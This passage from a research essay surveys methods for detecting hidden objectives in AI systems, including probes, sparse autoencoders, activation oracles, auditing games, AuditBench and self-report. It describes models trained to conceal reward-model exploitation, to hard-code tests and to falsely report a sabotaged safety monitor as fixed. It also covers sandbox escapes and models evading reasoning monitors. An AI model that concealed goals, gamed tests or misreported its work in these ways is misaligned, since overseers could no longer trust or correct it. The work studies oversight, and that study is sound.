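Another of their experiments supports this reading. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations in a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector didn't change how often the mouse went for the cheese. If the vector controlled how strongly the mouse pursued cheese, adding it should have made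 the mouse go for the cheese more often. The 11 channels therefore seem to carry information that the objective uses, and the rule that makes the mouse approach cheese is probably elsewhere in the network.

### Plans inside Sokoban networks

Researchers have had more success in finding plans. Many of their studies use a type of three-layer network that plays Sokoban and runs its layers three times before each move. Its designers gave it no planning procedure and no explicit model of how the game works, but it behaves as if it plans. For example, it solves 4.7% more levels when given extra time to process the first position. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes to look for concepts that a planner would need, traced how plans formed inside the network, and then altered the plans. The network's behaviour changed accordingly, which is good evidence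 that the plans guide its actions.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the network's plan without probes. They identified 59 of the network's 96 channels as *path channels*, which record future moves. For instance, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that when a box reaches that square, the agent will push it right.

To check this, they stopped selected channels from carrying information from one step to the next. The network's success rate fell by 57.6% when they did this to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. The difference isn't explained by there being more path channels, because the success rate still fell by 41.3% when they did it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random.

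They also edited the plan directly in 10,000 game positions, trying each time to make the agent choose a different move:

| What they edited | How often the agent made a different move as intended |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Activations found by a probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Activations found by a probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

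The agent-movement channels did worse partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and Taufeeque and colleagues included both situations.

The network plans by starting short paths at the boxes and at the targets, then extending them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, which lets another route form. If two paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues understood this well enough to improve the network by hand. It had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. They found similar structures in four other networks trained independently.

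An overseer who can read the agent's plan could see where a box was going before the agent pushed it, and could prevent a bad move without knowing why the agent had planned it. But a plan to push a box down twice and right twice is not an objective. It helps predict the agent's next few moves, but not what the agent would do in a new level or a new kind of puzzle.

On this account, the objective of getting boxes onto targets seems to lie largely in the weights that make targets a starting point for paths. Eight channels mainly mark where the targets and other objects are. Editing those channels might well send boxes to the wrong squares, but it would do so by changing where the targets appear to be. Making the agent avoid targets would probably require changing the weights that connect targets to plans.

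### Retargeting the search

If a system had the replaceable slot for its objective that Wentworth imagined, an overseer could change the objective as well as read it. Wentworth's method for doing this, *retargeting the search*, has three steps, which he sets out in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*:

1. Find the system's internal concept for what the developers want, such as "what the user intends".
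2. Find the system's general-purpose search process.
3. Set the target of the search to that concept.

Setting a system's objective directly would eliminate the inner alignment problem. This approach assumes that the system has a suitable concept to use as the target, and that training produces a search process that can work towards many different targets.

Wentworth acknowledges that several problems would remain even if both assumptions held. Developers might not find the target ready-made in the system, so they would probably have to express it in the system's own concepts. They would also have to reset the target repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. They would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligent system, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

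*The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises another problem with the target. A system may well have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but these could be very fuzzy. An intensive search for something that satisfies a fuzzy concept may find a result that technically fits but that nobody wanted.

The most serious objection is that search and objective may not be separable. One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that a system that can perform only 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and much of its skill would lie in generating good ones. If it generates them using rules of thumb that work only for its original goal, changing the target leaves those rules in place. Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine. If someone changed its goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, its rules for recognising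 winning moves would be no use, and it would have to recompute its tables of solved endgames.

Wentworth replied that many useful rules depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, a program can estimate the length of a route between any two squares by ignoring the walls and measuring the straight-line distance. He also noted that people can pursue almost any task they are given. One person's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. A system like this would often use its search on smaller problems along the way, so developers should change only the target of the overall search. The first commenter agreed that such a design was plausible but still expected real systems to depend more on skills specific to their training.

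So far, the small networks fit the commenter's expectation better. The Sokoban network does something close to a search, but its machinery for extending paths seems specific to that game. In the maze network, researchers can change where the cheese appears to be, but nobody has found a place where they could replace "cheese" with "gem". This is weak evidence about more capable systems, because each network learned only one task and didn't need a replaceable goal. Such a goal would be much more useful to a system that has to handle thousands of tasks.

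Language models handle thousands of tasks, and the closest thing they have to a slot for a goal is the prompt. Anyone can write a new goal there, and the model will usually work towards it. But the prompt doesn't always determine what the model does. METR found that o3 kept cheating after being told not to. To retarget such a model reliably, an overseer would have to find whatever outweighed the instructions.

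Retargeting also needs very good tools, because an overseer who has found only half of a search process can't retarget it. Weaker tools can still help with detection. The same commenter gave the example of *debate*, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even if the debaters could prove only that certain parts of a network were active, one could still point out that the other was thinking about making pathogens.

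### Sparse autoencoders

Language models are harder to probe than maze networks because nobody has a complete list of the concepts they might represent. Sparse autoencoders help by producing a list of candidates. They are small networks that break a model's activations into simpler parts, called *features*, which researchers hope will be easier to understand than individual units.

A researcher first runs the language model on a large amount of text and records its activations at one layer. They then train the autoencoder to rebuild each set of activations, a, from a few features:

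a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is a number, zero or greater, that represents how strongly the pattern is present. The constant b is the same for every text. There may be many thousands of patterns, but for any given text nearly all the f's should be zero. A common way to achieve this is to train the autoencoder to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

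where â is the rebuilt version of a. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using too many features. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two.

The features have no labels at this point. To label one, a person or another language model reads the passages in which the feature is most active and describes what those passages have in common. An overseer can then run the original language model on a new prompt and read the labels of the active features.

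Suppose a coding agent is working on a difficult bug, and the list includes "unit tests", "hard-coded values" and "deadlines". An overseer would have good reason to look more closely, since the agent may be planning to return memorised answers. But the same features could be active because the agent has noticed hard-coded values in someone else's code and intends to remove them. The list shows topics, but like the cheese probe, it doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing something or avoiding it.

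An overseer could learn more by strengthening or weakening a feature and watching what the agent does. If weakening the "hard-coded values" feature stops the agent from returning memorised answers, the feature plays some part in the cheating. But it might represent information that the objective uses, like the position of the cheese, rather than the objective itself. An objective may also be spread over many features, or have no feature if it consists of fixed rules in the weights.

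### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made oracles by fine-tuning copies of the models they wanted to study. They trained each copy on recorded activations paired with questions that had known answers. Some questions concerned the instructions a model had received, such as what tone to use. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether it was positive. In a third task, the oracle predicted up to 20 *tokens* (words or parts of words) that came just before or after those whose activations were recorded. The full training set contained about a million examples.

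To examine a model, the researcher runs it on a prompt and records its activations. They then write a question for the oracle, preceded by one placeholder for each recorded set of activations. As the oracle processes the question, a program adds the recorded activations to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders, shortly after they enter the network:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at a placeholder, v is the recorded activation, and the double bars mean length. Dividing v by its own length and multiplying by the length of h gives it the same length as h, so it is neither too weak to have an effect nor strong enough to overwhelm everything else. The oracle then answers the question as it would any other.

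In the main example, the model being examined has learned to play Taboo. It gives hints to get the user to guess a secret word, "tree", but never says the word. The oracle identifies both the secret word and what the model is trying to do from activations recorded at the start of the model's reply. Karvonen and colleagues present this as exposing a hidden objective.

The oracle might instead have reconstructed the original text from the activations and inferred the rest from that text, which researchers call *text inversion*. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 fictional people, then recorded their activations on prompts that contained only a name. When asked for facts such as the person's favourite food, oracles for three open-weight models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training. The figure for Claude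 Haiku 3.5 was 35%. The oracles recover some information that isn't in the text, but they are usually wrong.

Wrong answers are a particular danger when the question is about objectives. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often answer even when they have little evidence. If an overseer asks what a model's goal is, the oracle will probably name one, even if the model has no goal beyond answering the prompt. The cheese detector had the same flaw when its only options were the cheese and the gem.

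Newer oracles are somewhat better. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) wanted training questions that an oracle couldn't answer by text inversion. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two and write questions about the second part. The answers had to be hard to guess from the text of the first part, but plausibly present in its activations. This and other changes raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Its answers became more specific and contained fewer invented details, though they still find that oracles frequently make things up.

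An overseer can partly guard against this by asking the same question several times. In a Taboo test, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues asked ten times and accepted an answer only if it came up at least eight times, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but they discarded about four cases in five. Agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer, because an oracle can make the same mistake every time.

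### Has either tool found an objective?

The Taboo example comes closest to reading an objective, because the oracle described what the model was trying to achieve and not just a topic. But another team, Cywiński and colleagues, had trained the model specifically to play this game, so descriptions of its trained behaviour and its objective would be almost the same. The model might be trying to get the user to guess the word, or it might have a habit of giving hints about trees. These would lead to different actions if, for instance, the user needed something other than a hint to guess the word.

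Another experiment in *Activation Oracles* illustrates the difference between a topic and an objective. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to give bad advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and gave the oracle the difference between each model's activations before and after this training. A separate AI agent used the oracle's answers to work out what had changed. It scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the topic of the training, such as risky finance. A higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model. The score may understate the oracle's ability, because most of the models behaved normally outside their topic and there may have been little more to find. Still, an overseer who learns only that a model was trained on finance does not know whether it is trying to help or harm its users.

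By the working definition, neither tool has identified an objective in these experiments, because nobody has shown that what the tool described is the criterion the model uses to choose its actions. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle does not let researchers examine mechanisms or check hypotheses through targeted interventions. Its answers are better treated as hypotheses to test with other methods.

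For the Taboo model, a researcher could replace the activations that carry "tree" with those for "moon" and see whether the hints change. If the hints changed, the model must be using the secret word to choose them. But the word would be like the position of the cheese. The researcher would still have to find out what makes the model give hints at all.

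## How detection methods are tested

Karvonen and colleagues could check their oracle's answer about the Taboo game because another team had trained the model to play it and knew the secret word. With an ordinary model, nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore test detection methods on *model organisms*, models they train to have a known flaw. In an *auditing game*, one group trains such a model, and investigators who don't know the flaw try to find it.

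### Colognese's version

Hubinger proposed an auditing game for language models in 2021. In 2022, Colognese adapted the idea to test methods for finding high-level properties of a network, such as its objective. In his version, a blue team claims to have such a method, and a red team sets it a pass-or-fail test. A judge makes sure that the blue team passes by using its method rather than a shortcut. If the blue team passes, the red team designs a harder test.

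For example, the red team might train several maze networks to reach different objects, and the blue team would have to identify which object each network seeks. A harder test uses two chess models, one that tries to capture the king and one that tries to capture the queen, because these objectives are correlated. The red team could also train one network to collect as many objects as it can, and another to do so only until a certain time. This would test whether the method reveals how far into the future an objective extends.

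The judge is needed because watching a network's behavior is often easier than interpreting the network. Anyone can tell a competent chess player from one that moves at random by looking at a few games, but doing so doesn't test the blue team's method.

Colognese also raised a problem he could not fully resolve, which is that the red team needs a network that has the property and one that lacks it to test a detector, but can't confirm which is which without a working detector. The team can infer a lot from behaviour. For example, a network that wins at chess is probably optimizing in some way. Showing that a network lacks the property is harder, because even one that plays random moves might be optimizing internally.

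The difficulty is worse for objectives. Suppose the red team trains a mouse on mazes with cheese in the top right corner and believes the mouse has learned to seek cheese. If it has actually learned to go to the corner, a blue team that says so will fail the test.

### The reward-model sycophant

In 2025, Anthropic ran an auditing game on a language model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, and four human teams investigated it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt this "reward-model sycophant" from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. They trained it in three stages:

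1. They trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models favour things like chocolate in recipes, unnecessary decimal places, and answers that end by recommending films.
2. They had the model write several answers to each of many ordinary prompts, and another model counted how many biases each answer exploited. They then trained the model to prefer the answers with the highest counts to those with the lowest. They left five biases out of this stage.
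3. They had Claude interrogate the model in many different ways, then trained it to prefer answers that hid its objective to answers that revealed it.

Concealment also serves the model's objective, because one of the 52 biases is that reward models give extremely low scores to answers admitting that training flaws might affect a model's behaviour.

After the second stage, the model exploited the five omitted biases more often, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. This suggests that its habits share a criterion. That criterion might be to get high scores from reward models, but the documents described all 52 biases, so the model could instead have learned to act like the models in the documents.

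After the training in concealment, the model almost never revealed its objective, even to an interrogator who already knew the biases. Two other techniques prompt the model to write as someone other than an assistant. They exposed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from Anthropic's original model but essentially failed on the replica.

Sheshadri and colleagues had more success when they examined the model's internals. One sparse-autoencoder feature was active when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, added needless decimals or recommended films. It was also active on the documents from the first stage. This is good evidence that the model had connected these habits internally. But in the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so an investigator who read its usual label might have passed over it. Sheshadri and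 colleagues did not run an auditing game on the replica and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams uncovered the original model's objective. Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could talk to the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. The interpretability tools and a search through the training data were key to finding the objective.

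Even 42% may overstate how well the agent performs, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop it. An auditor outside the company might also not have the training data. Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### AuditBench

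A tool that works on one model organism may fail on another, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A fourth responds to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases and presenting the result as a complete solution.

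The team implanted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method trained a model on answers from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger method also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

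Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this last step, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The stronger method reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It can always chat with the target and write its instructions, and in most runs it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model decides whether any guess is correct. The team ran the agent 16 times on every target with each tool.

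With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many varied prompts, runs them all on the target and gives the agent the results. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. All three are *black-box* tools, which work only with a model's inputs and outputs. *White-box* tools, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, use its internals. They helped mainly on the easiest targets:

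| How the team trained the target | White-box tools, on average | Best black-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, weaker concealment | 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents, stronger concealment | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% |
| Conversations, weaker concealment | 34.4%, compared with 33.5% for chat alone | A modest gain at most |
| Conversations, stronger concealment | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | No tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points |

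The best tool's overall score therefore depends heavily on the models trained on documents. The four groups are the same size, so an average of 58.0% implies that the tool succeeded only about 31% of the time on models trained on conversations. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a real model would acquire a hidden flaw, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds.

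Adding a single tool sometimes greatly improved the agent's success rate. Some models express scepticism about regulating AI, but only when discussing specific legislation. On an easy version of this target, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder listed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools led to 15 successes each, so the agent didn't need to look inside this model to find the behaviour.

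### Finding evidence is not enough

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked how informative each tool's output was without an agent. Some tools that did well in this check failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

One reason is that agents often don't use good tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered one of the simpler tools, the agent never used it. This is partly why the versions with a helper model did much better, since the helper generates varied prompts that the agent doesn't produce itself.

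Tools can also distract the agent using them. One white-box tool alters a target's activations to make it more honest, but the altered models often produced false confessions of misalignment. The agent then pursued false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone. An overseer using this tool would have no easy way to tell true confessions from false ones.

The agent may not work out what its evidence means, even when the evidence is good. In the model that hard-codes test cases, the sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. As with the activation oracles, this identified only the topic. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the behaviour.

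A more capable investigator might close some of this gap. Haiku 4.5 was far from the strongest model available in 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how developers package a tool may matter less as agents improve. But better investigators would also have to investigate more capable targets, which may be better at hiding.

### What a correct guess establishes

An agent can succeed in AuditBench without knowing which of its guesses is right. It gets ten guesses, and a judge who has the answer picks out the correct one. An auditor of a real model has no such judge. With the best tool, the agent succeeds 58% of the time. If it can't rank its guesses and only one on each successful list is right, an average guess is right about 6% of the time (0.58 ÷ 10). The auditor would have to follow up each guess separately, which might be worthwhile but would take much more work than one might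 expect from a 58% success rate.

All 56 models also have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

The agent usually finds a behaviour rather than an objective. A model that hard-codes test cases might do so in order to pass tests, or out of habit when a problem is impossible, and the judge accepts the same guess in either case. The reward-model sycophant is a better test of objective detection because dozens of its behaviours serve one purpose. Colognese's difficulty remains even there, because successful investigators found what the developers had tried to implant, and the developers had no independent way to confirm which criterion the model had learned.

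Implanted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of it in ways researchers can often read. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a white-box method that uses this by comparing a target's weights with those of the model it came from and keeping only the strongest pattern in the difference. On AuditBench, the method substantially improved on earlier ones for models trained on documents but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations. If a flaw developed gradually during a model's main training, there might be no clean earlier version to compare the model with.

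### Rare flaws and false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 98% of models with a dangerous hidden objective (its *recall*) and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones. This would be far better than anything on AuditBench. Whether an overseer should believe its alarms still depends on how common dangerous models are, which is called the *base rate*. The share of alarms that are true is

(recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

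If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, this is

(0.98 × 0.001) / (0.98 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

so about 9% of alarms are true. Among 100,000 models, for instance, the detector would correctly flag 98 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. If half of all models are dangerous, the same detector gives

(0.98 × 0.5) / (0.98 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99

and nearly every alarm is true. Tests on model organisms are usually closer to this second case, so they can make a detector look much more trustworthy than it would be in ordinary use.

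A second test can help a lot. If it has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a model that fails both tests has about a 91% chance of being dangerous, even when the base rate is one in 1,000. But two tools that read the same activations probably won't make independent mistakes.

It's also hard to show that a false-alarm rate is as low as 1%. To be 95% confident of this, researchers would have to test about 300 harmless models without a single false alarm. They would also need to know that those models really were harmless.

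In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing and reported that the monitor was fixed.

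An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results without knowing which of the five models were saboteurs and which were benign. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

The agent alone would have exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, including explicit statements of intent, but lost them when it averaged its scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. This is another case of an agent failing to use evidence that a tool had surfaced. The human auditor found the examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

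The result is encouraging about *overt* sabotage, which is all that Treutlein and colleagues claim. They did not train the saboteurs to hide from an audit. The sample is also tiny. At the 95% confidence level, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78% despite no false alarms on two benign models, and recall could be as low as 37% despite the detection of all three saboteurs.

Base rates matter even more when auditors search individual transcripts, because there are so many of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. An initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a fourth, because it did not cover a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million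 transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Almost all the flags were therefore irrelevant to the question, as expected from a deliberately broad first scan. A broad scan followed by a closer review is a sensible way to look for something rare if the reviewer is reliable. But the auditors here knew what they were looking for, and a break-in leaves traces such as web addresses, while a hidden objective may leave none until the model acts on it.

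### What developers claim about their own models

The strongest public claim from Anthropic is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It states that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely" in the models it covers. A model that secretly pursued a harmful objective in most situations would presumably fall into this category. The report offers four supporting arguments:

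- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The particular processes used to train these models are somewhat unlikely to have produced it.
- The results of the alignment assessment make it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any one of the four arguments would support, which is reasonable if they are largely independent. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, that would weaken both the assessment of the current models and the reassuring experience with earlier ones. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment may appear only in certain contexts, where it could be harder to find.

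Anthropic has become less confident in its overall assessment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its risk rating for catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents in the hacking tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating three weeks later.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also rated the risk from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The company relied on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, interpretability research and tests by outside organisations, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute. In one test of more than 1,800 scenarios, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, an environment meant to isolate it from other systems. Most of the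 tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

This looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

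Interpretability tools give a rough idea of how often a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. An AI investigator with white-box tools reviewed the transcripts of Anthropic's automated audit, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had recognised a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the evidence connected this recognition to a concrete choice the model made. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether recognising a test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because without that information readers can't tell how far to discount the audit's results.

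The blogger thezvi, an outside commentator, tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the risk from misalignment remains low, though he thinks such ratings are ultimately based on "vibes".

OpenAI's published tests mostly measure behaviour. According to *How we measure alignment*, the system cards for its GPT-6.2 models cover whether agents get around restrictions, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive or unauthorised actions, follow unauthorised requests from other agents, or break the company's rules for model behaviour. OpenAI also observes its models in training and in real use, and has AI agents try to provoke misbehaviour. A hidden objective might show up in any of these, but none of the listed tests directly measures a model's objectives.

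An AI system's objectives may be getting harder to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, according to system card passages that thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

However, recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. OpenAI found that models that often reason about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models' beliefs about a test's purpose may partly explain the difference. For example, a model might ignore a warning in a test because it has concluded that the warning is just part of a puzzle. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though they gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour.

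## Can a system report its own objective?

Tests can give a misleading picture of what a model will do in real use, and even an accurate picture is usually compatible with several objectives. An overseer might therefore simply ask the system what it is aiming at. Four conditions have to hold before the overseer can rely on the answer:

- *Existence*: the system contains information about its objective.
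- *Access*: the process that produces the answer can use that information.
- *Question*: the overseer's question picks out the objective and not something similar.
- *Truthfulness*: the system answers in line with the information.

Suppose a coding agent's objective is to pass its tests. An overseer asks if it has any hidden goals, and it answers "no". The agent may have only coding habits, with nothing that represents passing tests as an aim. It may represent that aim but use the representation only when writing code, not when talking about itself. It may take "hidden" to mean unknown to its developers, who know that they rewarded passing tests. Or it may be lying. The overseer gets the same "no" in every case, but honesty training would help only if the agent is lying.

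Leaving lucky guesses aside,

P(true report) = P(existence) × P(access) × P(question) × P(truthfulness)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose existence and question each have a probability of 0.9, and access has a probability of 0.2. If training then raises truthfulness from 0.1 to 1, the chance of a true report rises from about 2% to only 16%. An experiment that guarantees the other three conditions and measures only truthfulness can therefore be a great success without telling an overseer much about real hidden objectives.

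### Does the system have anything to report?

Researchers usually test self-reports on model organisms, but it isn't always clear that these models know about their own flaws. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, argues that lie detectors need to be tested on models that verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. An accompanying post with the same title gives the example of a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it might produce the sentence as a reflex. The researchers surveyed seven families of model organisms and, for most of them, found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

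The same doubt applies to hidden objectives. If a model favours Russia's interests but denies doing so, it might be concealing an aim, or it might have one habit of favouring Russia and another of answering "no" to questions about bias. In the second case, making the model more honest wouldn't make it admit the bias.

AuditBench suggests that models are more likely to report a behaviour if they have read a description of it. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, those that had learned a behaviour from documents confessed far more often than those that had learned it from example conversations. The documents described the behaviour, so a model could repeat what it had read, while a model that learned only from examples would have had to work out a description for itself. A real system would probably acquire its objective more like the model that learned from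 examples, since training rewards what the system does and rarely includes a description of the objective it is acquiring.

### Can its answers draw on that information?

Some models can describe habits that nobody described to them. According to *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models fine-tuned to write insecure code could say so, in sentences such as "The code I write is insecure". However, *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this untrained ability as unreliable.

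A model's correct description of itself doesn't prove that it has special access to itself, because an outsider with the same evidence might give the same description. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) defines introspection as access to facts about oneself that can't be derived from one's training data alone. To test for it, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and compared each model with a different model that had the same information. The models predicted their own behaviour better than the other models predicted it.

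This kind of self-prediction may not extend to objectives. A model can predict its answer to a short question by working out the answer internally, without knowing why it would give it. Binder and colleagues also found that models struggled to predict their behaviour on tasks with long outputs, such as writing a story. An overseer most needs to know a system's objective on long tasks, where the system has time to pursue it.

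Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, don't count it as introspection when a model describes the process behind its creative writing. They do accept a minimal example, in which a model correctly infers its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. A model's fluent account of its motives seems closer to the creative writing case, since the model could assemble it from what people have written about their own motives.

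*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for introspection, *privileged access* and *second-order computation*. Privileged access means that a model's report depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. Second-order computation means that the model represents something about its own representations, such as that one of them has been tampered with. The paper argues that earlier experiments do not establish both.

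In one such experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label more. The model did well, but it may have relied on the sentences' meaning rather than its own activations, because many of the sentences in one group described unethical acts. When Singh and colleagues used groups that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

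In another experiment, a model had to report how strongly it relied on its memory over a false statement in its prompt, such as "Rome is the capital of France." A simple classifier given only the two names involved was slightly more accurate than Llama 3 70B (0.50 compared with 0.46).

Singh and colleagues also re-examined work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, who found that Claude models could sometimes detect patterns of activations he had added while they were running. Singh and colleagues added a comparison in which only the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in this case too, even when instructions explained the difference. These models may have detected only that something was unusual. The Claude models Lindsey tested might do better, but nobody outside Anthropic could run the same test on them.

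Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule could flag tampering whenever the activations grew too large, without representing anything about itself. Such a rule wouldn't meet all their requirements, but it would still be useful to an overseer if it were accurate. Privileged access matters more to an overseer than self-representation, because a model without that access can report only what another reader could infer from the same text.

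An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, which Singh and colleagues discuss, comes closer to what an overseer needs. The experimenters trained models to classify things using a randomly chosen weight for each feature. The models then reported these weights accurately, although random weights are very hard to guess. The reports might come from stored knowledge instead of live monitoring of the model's own processing, but stored knowledge would suit an overseer just as well. Under the working definition, an objective is the criterion by which a model chooses, and these weights are part of that criterion.

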